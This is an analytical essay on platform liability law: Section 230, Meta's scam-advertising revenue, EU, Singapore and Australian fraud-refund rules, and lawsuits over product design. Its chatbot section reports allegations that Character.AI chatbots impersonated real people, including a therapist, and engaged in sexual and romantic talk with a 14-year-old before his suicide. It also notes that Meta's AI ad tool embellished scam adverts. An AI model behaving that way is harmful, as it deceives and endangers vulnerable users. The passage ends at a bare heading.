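Marketplaces have escaped most liability for dangerous goods without relying on Section 230. Courts at first applied it to online sales, but later mostly asked whether the marketplace was a "seller", because sellers are strictly liable for injuries from defective products. In 2011 a federal court decided that eBay was not the seller of vacuum tubes that had poisoned a buyer with mercury, partly because nobody alleged that eBay had handled them.

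Ohio's courts used similar reasoning to protect Amazon after Logan Stiner, a high school student days from graduation, died in 2014 from caffeine powder a friend had bought on the site. According to his father's lawyers, customer reviews had already linked to reports of deaths from the powder.

Spier and Van Loo argue that a court can't tell who could have prevented an injury from who possessed the product. Amazon can remove a listing whether or not the goods pass through its warehouse. A federal appeals court accepted this reasoning in 2019, in the case of a woman blinded in one eye by a recoiling dog lead. It noted that Amazon was "fully capable, in its sole discretion, of removing unsafe products". The full court later set that decision aside to rehear the case. California courts held Amazon strictly liable for a laptop battery in 2020 and a hoverboard in 2021, but most courts have sided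 with Amazon.

Spier and Van Loo cite newspaper reporting that for years Amazon assigned only a handful of employees to police its marketplace. Amazon later built a largely automated system that it says blocks bad sellers before they can list anything. Most courts were still ruling for Amazon at the time, so either bad publicity or the threat of losing in court could explain the change. Walmart and Target vetted their online sellers much more strictly, although courts protected Walmart's marketplace too. The law therefore can't explain the difference between the companies, which probably reflects habits Walmart and Target already had as store owners.

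### Copyright: conditional protection and Content ID

Section 230 has never covered copyright, so copyright allows a comparison within the same companies. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 gives platforms a safe harbour, which protects them from liability if they meet certain conditions. A platform must promptly remove infringing material when the copyright owner sends a notice or when it learns of the infringement another way, and it must cut off repeat infringers. It doesn't have to search for infringements. An uploader can object, and the platform then restores the material unless the owner sues. Spier and Van Loo attribute the rule being stricter than Section 230 largely to Hollywood's influence, and note that a federal working group had studied the question for two years.

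In March 2007 the media company Viacom sued YouTube for $1 billion. That October YouTube launched Content ID, which compares every upload with reference files that copyright owners have supplied. When it finds a match, the owner can block the video, track it or take the advertising money. Google, which owns YouTube, said in 2018 that it had spent more than $100 million on the system. According to Spier and Van Loo, YouTube handled over 1.5 billion copyright actions in 2022, more than 99% of them automatically. YouTube's reports show that owners choose to take the advertising money in about 90% of Content ID claims, although Spier and Van Loo write that the vast majority of the actions led to removal.

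The 1998 Act doesn't require anything like Content ID. YouTube had promised Warner Music such a system in a 2006 licensing deal, before the lawsuit. So the Act wasn't the only cause, and perhaps not the main one. But music and film companies could bargain with YouTube partly because they could sue it. People libelled or harassed on YouTube don't have that leverage, and nobody has built a comparable system for them.

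Part of that difference is technical, because software can match a known song far more easily than it can judge whether a statement is true. In 2009 Microsoft developed PhotoDNA, which recognises known images of child abuse. Large platforms adopted it even though courts shielded them from victims' lawsuits, but they were still subject to federal criminal law and faced public disgust.

The copyright system also removes too much. Jennifer Urban and colleagues examined a sample of takedown requests in 2016, most of them sent to Google's search engine, and found reasons to doubt nearly 30%. About one in 25 targeted material that didn't match the copyrighted work. On YouTube, uploaders disputed fewer than 1% of Content ID claims in the first half of 2021, but they won 60% of those disputes, or about 2.2 million. Many other uploaders may have had a good case but not disputed the claim for fear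 of losing their accounts.

### FOSTA: platforms closed whole services

In 2018 Congress narrowed Section 230's protection by passing FOSTA, which allows victims of sex trafficking to sue platforms that knowingly took part and allows states to prosecute. The law also made it a federal crime to run a website with intent to promote or facilitate prostitution.

Two days after the Senate passed the bill, Craigslist closed its personal adverts in the United States, including those of people simply looking for a partner. The company said it could not take the risk without endangering its other services. Reddit banned several forums in the same week. The timing and Craigslist's statement make the closure of its personal adverts an unusually clear case of a liability rule causing a business decision.

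The personal adverts were free, which helps to explain why Craigslist closed them. Screening them would have cost money, while closing them cost almost no revenue. In Spier and Van Loo's example, the platform keeps a valuable post only because it earns more from the post than it pays in damages. A platform that earns nothing from a service would close it over even a small risk of liability, however much users value it.

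The evidence on trafficking itself is poor. The FBI seized Backpage, the largest site for sex adverts, under older laws five days before the president signed FOSTA, so nobody can separate the effects of the two events. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2021 that prosecutors had used the new federal crime only once, and that adverts had moved to sites hosted abroad. In a 2020 survey by the sex workers' group Hacking//Hustling, nearly three quarters of 98 online respondents said their finances had become less stable, and about a third reported more violence from clients. The group recruited respondents through its own contacts and had no comparison group, so the survey supports the claim of harm but cannot show its extent.

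YouTube and Craigslist reacted so differently partly because of how the two laws work. Copyright law protects a platform from liability if it follows set steps after receiving a notice. FOSTA sets out no such steps, and violating it can bring a prison sentence. YouTube also earned money from the videos it kept. Two cases with so many differences are suggestive at best, but they are consistent with the economic prediction that a platform will build tools if doing so protects it from liability and the service is worth keeping.

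### What platforms spend

Nobody has measured how much Section 230 changed spending on safety, because platforms rarely publish what they spend and every American platform has had the same protection since 1996. The evidence from their conduct is mixed. Facebook disables more than a billion accounts a year, though it has no general duty to do so. Twitter dismissed much of its staff and cut back on moderation after Elon Musk bought it in 2022, and it didn't return to its old policies when advertisers left.

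Payment companies have sometimes gotten platforms to remove harmful content when victims couldn't. In December 2020, Visa and Mastercard stopped processing payments on Pornhub after a newspaper exposed videos of abuse there. Within days, Pornhub took down every video from an unverified user, which was most of its library.

Spier and Van Loo rely on evidence from other industries to assess how liability affects innovation. One study found that manufacturers did more research as liability rose from low to moderate levels and less when it became very high. Another found that caps on damages for pain and suffering were followed by fewer patents on medical devices. Spier and Van Loo respond to the worry about small firms by citing a study in which rising liability risk led to about 20% more small companies in the American economy. This is a weak answer because the study attributed the increase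 to large firms moving dangerous work into small companies with few assets to lose. That is an example of the judgment-proof problem and doesn't show that liability is good for start-ups.

### Repeal efforts in late 2026

Section 230 was still in force in early December 2026. A 2024 House draft would have ended it at the end of 2025, and in December 2025 Senators Lindsey Graham and Richard Durbin introduced a bill to repeal it two years after enactment. Bills that have not passed will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and Durbin retires then.

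Repeal alone would not improve the rule, because courts would go back to pre-1996 libel law. Under that law, Prodigy faced greater liability than CompuServe because it moderated users' posts. Supporters of a delayed repeal mostly see it as a way to make technology companies negotiate over a replacement.

Narrower bills have got further. Mollenkamp (2026), in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*, reported in November that a bill by Durbin and Senator Josh Hawley was part of an amendment to the Senate's annual defence bill. It would let more victims of child sexual exploitation sue platforms that intentionally, knowingly or recklessly promoted or facilitated the abuse. The two senators also introduced a bill to stop platforms from forcing such cases into private arbitration. One law professor told the senators that without this second bill the victims would have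 "a right in name only". In January the Senate passed another bill on sexual deepfakes, but the House had not taken it up.

The House and Senate also disagree about children's safety. Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026) described rival proposals on whether social networks should owe young users a duty of care. According to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*, a Senate committee has approved four bills on addictive design and chatbots, and several senators call the package the House passed "toothless".

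Courts have narrowed Section 230's protection faster than Congress has. By March 2026 juries had returned verdicts against Meta in cases about social media addiction, which concern the design of the service more than any particular post. On 10 August the federal appeals court for the western states ruled that Section 230 is a defence against liability, not an immunity from being sued. Meta and TikTok therefore can't immediately appeal when a trial judge rejects the defence, and more than 3,000 lawsuits can proceed. Techdirt objects that Congress wrote "no cause of action may be brought", and that a defence available only after years of litigation doesn't help a small site. That is a fair point about small sites, but Meta and TikTok can withstand the delay.

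## Scam advertising on Meta, and laws that make platforms share the loss

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, took in $164.5 billion in 2024, almost all of it from advertising. Some of its advertisers are scammers, and when one of them takes a user's savings, the user or her bank bears the loss while Meta keeps what the scammer paid for the advert. Companies rarely reveal how they weigh such income against the cost of preventing harm. Some of Meta's calculations are public because Reuters saw internal documents covering about four years and described them in November and December 2025. The articles won a Pulitzer Prize, and The Pulitzer Prizes have republished them.

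### What the documents recorded

In late 2024 Meta projected that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from adverts for scams and banned goods. This total includes adverts for illegal casinos and banned medical products as well as fraud. Adverts with clear signs of fraud brought in about $7 billion a year, and staff estimated that users saw 15 billion of them every day.

Those two figures imply that Meta earned about $1.28 for every thousand views. If it had to repay victims, repaying one $1,000 loss would cancel the income from roughly 780,000 views.

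Meta's software estimates how likely each advertiser is to be a fraudster. The company automatically banned an advertiser only if that estimate was at least 95%. Suspected fraudsters below that threshold could keep advertising, but from 2024 they had to pay more to win the auctions for Meta's advertising space. Meta would not block a small advertiser until it had been flagged for financial fraud at least eight times, and some big spenders could be flagged more than 500 times without being blocked.

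The higher prices, which staff called "penalty bids", deter fraudsters with thin margins. Meta said tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower advertising revenue. But Meta kept the extra money, which made up for part of the revenue it lost by selling fewer scam adverts, and victims received none of it.

In the first half of 2025, Meta also barred the team that vetted suspicious advertisers from taking action that would cost the company more than 0.15% of total revenue, or about $135 million. Meta estimated that the scam adverts with the highest legal risk earned it $3.5 billion every six months. Even if the team had used the whole allowance on those adverts, it could have removed less than 4% of them by revenue. The allowance also had to cover revenue lost when the team blocked honest adverts by mistake. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the 0.15% came from a revenue projection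 and was not a hard limit.

### The calculation when others bear the loss

The precaution regulators most often ask for is verifying each advertiser's identity before its adverts run. Meta's staff estimated what verification would cost and what the company risked without it.

| Item | Meta's internal estimate |
|---|---|
| Yearly revenue from high-risk scam adverts | $7 billion |
| Fines it expected over scam adverts | Up to $1 billion |
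| Cost of verifying all advertisers | About $2 billion |
| Revenue lost by blocking unverified advertisers | Up to 4.8% of the total, or $7.9 billion at 2024 levels |
| Cost if Europe and Britain made it liable for users' scam losses | Up to $9.3 billion |

As long as victims and banks bear the loss, verification could cost Meta almost $10 billion and save it at most $1 billion in fines. In a November 2024 document, staff wrote that revenue from the riskiest scam adverts almost certainly exceeded "the cost of any regulatory settlement", and that Meta's leaders had decided to act only in response to impending regulation. Stone denied that this was company policy.

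As the last row of the table shows, liability in Europe and Britain alone could cost Meta more than the high-risk adverts earn worldwide, in which case selling them would lose money. The $9.3 billion estimate is an upper limit, and a company preparing to lobby against a rule has some reason to overestimate its cost. Verification alone would not prevent all of these costs, so if Meta were liable it would need other precautions too.

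One of those is a lower threshold for banning advertisers. Suppose an average advertiser brings Meta $1,000, and a fraudulent one costs its victims $5,000. If Meta had to repay the victims, it would gain by banning any advertiser more than 20% likely to be a fraudster, because a 20% chance of owing $5,000 is an expected loss of $1,000. Without liability, its only reasons to ban a likely fraudster would be fines and its reputation.

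A 20% threshold would be too strict, since four in five advertisers at that threshold would be honest. If each of those would have made $2,000 profit from its adverts, the best threshold for everyone combined is about 43%. This is the over-removal problem again, but a liable firm would also have more reason to find out which suspects are honest. A company that verifies advertisers for Google quoted Meta at least $20 per advertiser, which Meta's staff thought was too expensive. Stone said Meta turned the company down because its checks took too long. In the example, $20 is little to pay to keep an honest $1,000 customer.

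Platforms can have reasons other than liability to verify advertisers. Google has the same protection under Section 230 as Meta, but it began moving to universal verification in 2020 and has verified more than 90% of its advertisers. Meta's staff noted in 2025 that it was easier to advertise scams on Meta than on Google. Immunity allowed Meta to avoid the expense of universal verification, but that was still a choice its managers made.

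Meta's experience with Chinese advertisers suggests that it could have prevented much more scam advertising. Chinese companies can't reach Chinese users through Facebook, but they buy adverts aimed at people abroad, and about 19% of Meta's revenue from these adverts came from scams and other banned content. A special team cut the share to 9% in the second half of 2024. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share was back up to about 16%. When staff later asked whether to punish the Chinese agencies behind many of the adverts, a colleague replied that "the revenue impact is too high". Stone said the team was always temporary and that the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide.

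### Meta's reply

Stone called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive". He said Meta later found that the estimate included many legitimate adverts, but he declined to give the corrected figure. He also said the documents that Reuters saw gave a selective view. Leaked documents can be selective, and outsiders cannot check these against the rest of Meta's records. The $7 billion estimate for the narrower category is less open to the objection that it includes legitimate adverts, although it also depends on Meta's software correctly identifying scams.

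According to Stone, user reports of scam adverts fell by 58% over 18 months, and Meta removed more than 134 million pieces of scam advertising in 2025 up to early November. PPC Land, a trade site for advertisers, quotes Jonathan Bellack, a former Google employee, who objected that Meta doesn't say how many adverts it carries. He added that reports could fall because people give up on reporting. That is plausible, since Meta's staff estimated in 2023 that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports about fraudsters who sent messages to users. The 134 million removals also can't be compared with the 15 billion daily views, because Meta may show one advert thousands of times.

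Meta aimed to cut the share of its revenue from scams and banned goods from 10.1% in 2024 to 7.3% by the end of 2025 and 5.8% in 2027. At its 2024 revenue, the 2027 target would still leave about $9.5 billion a year from these sources.

### What Meta did when fraud became expensive

Taiwan is the best test of whether fines change Meta's behaviour. In 2023 it passed a law requiring platforms to verify financial advertisers, and Meta asked for more time. Regulators were unhappy with the results, and in 2024 they told Meta to verify all advertisers or be fined $180,000 for each unverified scam advert. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed its profit in Taiwan, and the company rushed to verify advertisers before the deadline.

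Taiwan's government says that investment scam adverts then fell by 96% and scam adverts impersonating people by 94%. Meta's own tests in the places that required verification found that the requirement immediately cut scam adverts by up to 29%. The government's figures may be higher partly because it also scanned adverts with its own AI system, opened a portal for public reports, and counted only two kinds of scam. Meta's documents record why it complied, so the evidence that money changed its conduct is much better than for most of the laws in the earlier sections.

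The worldwide benefit was smaller than Taiwan's. Many scam advertisers select several countries at once, and when Meta blocked an advert in Taiwan, its system showed the advert more often elsewhere. Staff noted that this recovered much of the lost revenue but also moved the harm to other countries. British scam losses may have similarly moved abroad after banks had to give refunds.

Meta avoided a verification rule in Japan. Its staff had noticed that officials judged how common scams were by searching its public library of adverts. The staff worked out which words the officials were likely to use, searched for them repeatedly and deleted the scams they found. Meta then added the method to a "playbook" for other countries. Stone said this was not misleading, because deleting an advert from the library also removes it from the platform. The deleted adverts did leave the platform, but Meta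 had chosen them according to what regulators would see. A firm that faces inspection but no liability can save money by concentrating on what inspectors check. If it had to pay for every loss, a scam would cost it the same whether or not inspectors were likely to find it.

### Suing Meta in American courts

The attorney general of the US Virgin Islands sued Meta in December 2025, citing the Reuters articles. Other plaintiffs had already sued over particular scams. They included several groups of investors who had clicked on Facebook and Instagram adverts for clubs that offered stock tips. Tushnet (2026), in *Meta’s AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says*, describes one advert that appeared to show the television investor Kevin O'Leary. The clubs' organisers persuaded members to buy shares in small Chinese companies and sold their own shares at the inflated price.

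Judge Richard Seeborg ruled on two of these cases in California on 24 March 2026, with opposite results. Section 230 protects a platform only against claims over content that somebody else created. In Bouck v. Meta, the investors said the scammers had used Meta's advertising tool, Advantage+, and its AI had written some of the false text and made images for the adverts. Seeborg held that Section 230 did not protect Meta if that was true. In Suddeth v. Meta, the investors said Meta's algorithms had helped spread the adverts. Section 230 barred that claim because the scammers alone had written the lies.

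The Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz had placed test adverts promising 10% a week, and the tool suggested new versions, one of which began "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" If other courts follow Seeborg, platforms will have a reason to stop AI tools from embellishing suspicious adverts, but no new reason to stop showing those adverts.

The Bouck investors defeated Meta's Section 230 defence, but Seeborg dismissed their case on 11 June. In *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (Goldman, 2026), the law professor Eric Goldman explains that the argument that defeated this defence gave Meta another. If Meta helped to write the false adverts, the case was about false statements that led people to buy shares, and a 1998 federal law bars such group claims under state law. Another judge dismissed two similar cases in July. The Bouck investors could try a claim under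 federal securities law, but Goldman expects it would be very difficult to plead.

Meta also argued that it hadn't known about the fraud because software had reviewed the adverts. In March Seeborg called this "confounding", since Meta had chosen to use the software. Goldman objects that Seeborg barely examined what it means for a machine to know something. The answer affects how platforms build the software that scores advertisers for fraud. If a review by software never counts as knowledge, a company can avoid liability by automating the work, but if every warning from the software counts, the company has a reason to build a less sensitive detector, much as the Prodigy ruling penalised moderation.

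The federal appeals court for the western states ruled in 2024 that Section 230 does not stop scam victims from suing Meta for breach of contract. But Judge Seeborg read Meta's terms as setting rules for users and only aspirations for the company, and concluded that Meta had broken no promise. Companies can avoid this kind of claim by keeping their terms vague.

Santa Clara County, California, sued Meta over scam adverts in state court on 11 May 2026. According to BLB&G's *Santa Clara County Counsel Files Landmark Civil Prosecution* (2026), the complaint alleges that Meta earns $7 billion a year from these adverts and charges suspected scammers premium prices instead of stopping them. These allegations closely match the Reuters articles, so they aren't independent evidence for that reporting. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Sued by California County Over 'Scam' Advertisements* (2026) reported that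 the county wants a court order, civil penalties and restitution for victims. The Consumer Federation of America, an association of consumer groups, has also sued Meta over scam advertising.

The Stanford Daily's *'A battle worth fighting'* (2026) reported that the county accuses Meta of helping to create and target the adverts, and of misleading the public about its efforts to stop scams. The first accusation follows the argument that worked in Bouck. The second is about Meta's own statements, which Section 230 covers less clearly. Goldman told American Banker, in *Scam ads used a BofA exec. Now Meta faces the fallout*, that Section 230 could still block state-law claims like the county's. The securities law that ended Bouck is less of an obstacle, because most scam adverts don't sell listed shares.

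### Three ways to split the loss

Lawmakers elsewhere have tried to divide losses among banks, telephone companies and platforms. Britain's refund rule makes the sending and receiving banks each pay half and leaves platforms out. The EU, Singapore and Australia have each chosen a different arrangement.

| | Who pays the victim first | When somebody else pays | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Her bank, for the frauds covered | A platform repays the bank if it knew of the fraud and left it up | Most scams in which the victim approved the payment |
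| Singapore | Her bank, if it missed a listed duty | A telecoms firm pays if the bank did its duty and the telecoms firm did not | Platforms, and all payments the victim approved |
| Australia | Nobody automatically | Any bank, telecoms firm or platform at fault pays | The victim needs a finding of fault |

### The EU: the bank refunds, then claims from the platform

Negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, agreed on the Payment Services Regulation in November 2025 (European Parliament, *Payment services deal*). The Council adopted its position on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to 0 (Berryman, 2026, *Two EU sites, two clocks*). A parliamentary committee approved the text on 1 December, and Parliament's final vote is due on 14 December (The Portugal Brief, 2026, *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back*). The regulation applies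 21 months after it enters into force, so autumn 2028 at the earliest.

The bank pays first. It must refund unauthorised payments, as it does now, and also payments a customer approved because someone posed as her bank, using a channel such as the bank's phone number, email address or a copy of its website. She has to tell the bank promptly and report the fraud to the police. The bank then has 15 business days to refund the full amount or explain its refusal. It can refuse if it proves that she was fraudulent or grossly negligent.

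The bank can then claim from a platform that stored the fraudulent content. The agreed text, published as the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), takes its test from the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on platforms. A platform is protected from liability if it did not know about the illegal content and removed it promptly after learning of it. If it fails that test and the content led to a payment that the bank had to refund, the platform must compensate the bank.

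Suppose a fake bank page on a social network leads 30 customers to lose €1,000 each, and their bank reports the page after the first ten losses. If the network removes the page within hours, the bank bears nearly all of those ten losses. If the network ignores the report and the other twenty customers lose their money, the bank refunds €30,000 and can claim €20,000 back from the network. The regulation requires banks to report online fraud to platforms, and they will want to do so quickly because a report gives them evidence that the platform knew.

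The rule therefore rewards platforms for removing scam adverts quickly after a warning, but gives them little reason to check adverts before the first victim sees them. British banks that receive scam money have a stronger incentive to prevent fraud, because they pay their share even if nobody warned them. It will also matter whether a software fraud score counts as knowledge of a scam. If a 90% score did, Meta's old 95% threshold would become expensive in Europe.

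The regulation also requires the largest platforms and search engines to ask anyone advertising a regulated financial service for proof of authorisation, make best efforts to check it, and refuse the advert if the advertiser doesn't provide it. An automated check against an official register would catch many swindlers, though some might copy a genuine firm's number. Only the advertiser is responsible for the accuracy of the information, so a platform that checked properly would not be at fault for accepting a convincing forgery.

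The larger gap is in what banks must refund. The Bouck investors sent their money willingly to buy shares, and nobody posed as their bank. A European bank would owe them nothing under these provisions, so a platform would have no refund to reimburse, however many warnings it had ignored. The same applies to shopping and romance scams, and to fraudsters who pose as the police or a relative. The legislators explained that refunding every fraud would cost payment firms too much and might make customers careless. That reasoning supports limits on what banks pay, but it doesn't explain why a platform that ignored a warning shouldn't have to compensate the victim directly.

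René Repasi, one of Parliament's negotiators, called the platform rule a "win for Parliament", Agence Europe reported. Freshfields' *PSD3/PSR* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the rule as what remained after negotiators discussed and dropped wider liability for technology companies. Telephone companies must act against faked caller numbers, but no similar rule makes them repay banks.

Under the new regulation, customers also lose the immediate refund that the EU Court of Justice confirmed in the Tukowiecka case. A bank with good reason to suspect gross negligence can withhold the refund for up to 15 business days while it investigates, and can then refuse it. Negotiators had settled the regulation's text before the ruling.

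The rule does not yet apply, so there is no evidence of its effects. Fines may influence Meta sooner. On 3 December 2026 the European Commission accused Meta of failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam adverts, according to PYMNTS's *EU Wants Meta to Beef Up Anti-Scam Protections* (2026). The Digital Services Act allows fines of up to 6% of worldwide annual revenue, or about $9.9 billion based on Meta's 2024 revenue. That is roughly Meta's highest estimate of the cost of universal verification, and about ten times the fines its staff had expected.

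### Singapore: a queue of duties

Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, which took effect in December 2024, grew out of a scam against customers of one bank, OCBC. In late 2021, scammers sent text messages that appeared to come from the bank, and about 790 customers lost S$13.7 million after entering their details on fake websites. OCBC refunded them all as a gesture of goodwill. Regulators then developed a standing rule for cases in which a scammer impersonates a genuine organisation, the victim enters their details on a fake site, and the scammer uses those details to take the victim's money.

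The rule applies to the bank first. The bank must delay high-risk actions for 12 hours after someone activates a new digital security token, send alerts for payments and risky changes, let customers report fraud or freeze their accounts at any hour, and watch for accounts that someone is emptying quickly. If it failed in any of these duties, it bears the whole loss. If it met them all, the rule then applies to the telecoms firm, which must accept messages with a sender's name only from authorised companies and block texts containing known scam links. If the telecoms firm failed in either duty, it bears the whole loss. If both companies complied, the victim bears the loss but can still complain to an ombudsman or sue.

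If a victim loses S$20,000, her bank sent no alert, and her telecoms firm let through a link it should have blocked, the bank pays all S$20,000 and the telecoms firm pays nothing. Regulators make banks pay first because banks hold customers' money. This order is simple and saves the victim from working out who was more at fault, but a careless telecoms firm pays only if the bank was not also careless.

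This is a negligence rule with a written list of precautions. A bank can know in advance exactly what it has to build, which is a great advantage over a vague duty of care. But it gains nothing under the framework from a precaution that isn't on the list, so regulators have to update the list as scammers change their methods. By contrast, a British bank that stops a new kind of scam saves its share of the refund, even if no regulator anticipated that scam.

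Liability probably didn't prompt most of Singapore's safeguards. After the OCBC fraud, regulators and banks agreed on the 12-hour delay and the emergency freeze, and banks introduced them in 2022. Senders of texts that carry an organisation's name have had to register since January 2023. The framework later made companies liable for losses if they neglected precautions, most of which already existed.

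The framework also covers only a small part of the problem. Singapore's police recorded about S$1.1 billion of scam losses in 2024, and all types of phishing together made up about S$59 million of that. In more than 80% of cases, the victims had transferred the money themselves, so the framework would not have helped them. Singapore has relied on other powers for those cases. Since July 2025, the police have been able to order banks to restrict the accounts of people who refuse to believe they are being scammed.

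The framework does not cover platforms, although Singapore's police said in 2024 that more than 90% of the country's social media scam victims had met the scammer on Facebook or Instagram. Separate laws let the government order platforms to act. Singapore and Taiwan were the two places where Meta's system did not run Horwitz's test adverts, which suggests that direct orders with penalties can have at least some of the effect of liability.

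### Australia: duties for three industries

Australia's Parliament passed the Scams Prevention Framework Act in February 2025. The government chose to put legal duties on banks, telecoms firms and digital platforms, including social media, messaging and paid search advertising. It refused consumer groups' request for automatic refunds on the British model, arguing that guaranteed refunds would attract scammers and that banks could not stop fraud alone.

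Each firm must take reasonable steps to prevent, detect, report, disrupt and respond to scams. Codes for each industry are to set out the details. A firm that fails to take these steps can face a penalty of more than A$50 million, which goes to the state. To seek compensation, a victim first complains to the firm, then to the Australian Financial Complaints Authority, a free service that will handle complaints against all three industries. Victims can also sue. If several firms were at fault, they share the loss.

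Of the three laws, this one does the most to hold liable the party best placed to prevent each scam. In a case like Bouck, the social network that sold the advert could owe the victim money directly, even if her bank had done nothing wrong. The law also addresses firms' fear of blocking honest customers by protecting a firm that, in good faith, stops suspicious activity for up to 28 days while it investigates.

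The weakness of Australia's law is that it does not cover victims by default. A victim has to complain, and someone has to decide whether each firm took reasonable steps, using records that the firms hold. If many victims give up, firms have less reason to prevent the losses, as with the bank in the worked example. Australian firms also face heavy penalties, which give them more reason to act than that bank had, but only if the regulator imposes them. Meta's staff considered expected fines of $1 billion affordable, but they took Taiwan's fines seriously because those applied to every advert.

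The framework is too new for anyone to have measured its effect. Reported scam losses in Australia had already fallen from A$3.1 billion in 2022 to about A$2.0 billion in 2024, before any firm had duties under the Act, which is a reason not to give refund rules too much credit. In those years banks made voluntary commitments, and the government opened a National Anti-Scam Centre to pass reports between industries. Losses fell by 26% in 2024 alone, more than the 21% that Frontier Economics measured in the first year of Britain's refund rule, but the two countries count losses differently, so the percentages don't show which policy works better. The prospect of legislation may also have reduced losses, since Australian firms knew it was coming and Meta's documents show that a firm may do a good deal to prevent a law.

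## Chatbots in court: what changed after the first lawsuits

Section 230 protects a platform much less if the harm came from something the company built rather than from its users' posts. Lawyers first won on that distinction in a case about a speedometer in a photo app, and have since used it against social networks and chatbots.

### The speed filter

In May 2017 three young men died when their car left a Wisconsin road at about 113 miles an hour. Minutes earlier, one of them had used Snapchat's Speed Filter, which displays the phone's speed on a photo. Snapchat rewards users with trophies and streaks without explaining how to earn them. The parents of two of the men alleged that many users suspected there was a reward for reaching 100 miles an hour, and that the company, Snap, knew or should have known this.

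A trial judge dismissed the case under Section 230, but a federal appeals court revived it. Judge Wardlaw explained in *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021) that the parents were suing Snap as the designer of a product, not as the publisher of users' posts. Snap had built the filter and the rewards, and it could have made them safer without changing users' posts, for instance by disabling the filter in a fast-moving car.

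The court also said the parents could not blame Snap for showing the young men their friends' speeding videos, because the friends had made those. It did not decide whether the filter had caused the crash. Goldman (2021), in *The Ninth Circuit's Confusing Ruling Over Snapchat's Speed Filter*, expected the parents to lose anyway. He thought Section 230 would still cover most lawsuits because most alleged design defects cause harm through users' content.

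Snap removed the filter about six weeks after the ruling, saying that few people used it. According to the parents, the company had kept it despite news stories, a petition and at least three earlier accidents. The timing suggests that the prospect of a trial mattered, though a little-used feature is also easy to give up.

### The social media trials

Thousands of families, school districts and states then sued Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube over features such as endless feeds and late-night notifications, which they said made children use the apps compulsively. In October 2023 Judge Carolyn Kuhl in Los Angeles dismissed the claims that the apps were defective products, but let the families argue that the companies had designed them negligently. *Court's Ruling re Defendants' Motion to Strike* (California Superior Court, 2024) addressed how far Section 230 limited those claims. Kuhl then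 sent three cases to juries, according to *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss* (Atkins, 2025). Meta raised Section 230 again before the first trial, and the California Superior Court (2026) found nothing new in its argument.

The plaintiff in that trial, a young woman known as K.G.M., had used YouTube and Instagram since childhood. TikTok and Snap settled with her before it began. On 25 March 2026 the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded her $6 million, half of it in punitive damages. Meta's share was $4.2 million. If 3,000 other claimants each won that much from Meta, it would owe them $12.6 billion. Many would lose or win less, but the possible total shows why companies fear the combined liability from these trials more than any one award.

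A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading the public about children's safety on its apps. In August, a court there also ordered the company to pay for a $567 million fund to reduce the harm.

The design argument does not work everywhere. According to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, a federal court in New York dismissed addiction claims because the state's product liability law requires a physical injury.

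Later in August, Meta settled with 47 states, less than ten days into another trial. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) puts the guaranteed payments at $12 billion and the maximum at $17.1 billion. The guaranteed amount is about 7% of Meta's 2024 revenue and twelve times what its staff had expected to pay in fines over scam adverts. Meta admitted no wrongdoing, and private lawsuits continue.

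JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) described a general two-hour daily limit for teenagers across Facebook and Instagram, and a block between midnight and 6 a.m. Within a year, Meta must also be able to distinguish children under 13, teenagers and adults to a set standard of accuracy. An outside auditor will check Meta's work, though the public will probably never see the reports.

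Meta owes about $5 billion of the total only if TikTok, YouTube and Snap become bound by similar rules, and its own limits would then tighten too. Paying to have rivals constrained makes commercial sense for Meta, because a company that makes only its own product less absorbing loses users to them. For example, a teenager whom Instagram locks out at midnight can open TikTok.

The deal is the best evidence in this area that lawsuits change design, because its terms include the changes. James Steyer, who runs the advocacy group Common Sense Media, credited both the evidence emerging at trial and a bill pending in California.

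### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI, made by Character Technologies, lets people talk to chatbots that play characters, many written by users. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with them. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. She alleged that the chatbots posed as real people, including a therapist, and had sexual conversations with a child. She also alleged that the company had no effective age check and did nothing to alert his parents.

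Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output, as it protects films and video games, and did not rely on Section 230. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the claims. She accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech, but was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that words strung together by a language model are speech. The title *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* overstates the ruling, because she left open whether a chatbot's output is speech.

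She did treat the app as a product, within limits. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* explains that the claims could proceed if they arose from defects in the app and not from the ideas expressed in it. A missing age check is clearly a defect in the app. A chatbot's habit of telling a lonely teenager that it loves him is much harder to classify, because it is a design choice that consists of words.

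Google and the founders also remained in the case. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas had worked on chatbots at Google before founding Character.AI, and Google rehired them in August 2024 as part of a deal reportedly worth $2.7 billion. Garcia's lawyers at the Tech Justice Law Project stressed that founders could be held responsible for their personal involvement in a product. That would remove some of the protection that founders normally get from a start-up with few assets.

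In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas on undisclosed terms. As a result, no jury decided whether the chatbot caused the death, and no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning. Other judges may follow her ruling but do not have to.

### Raine v. OpenAI

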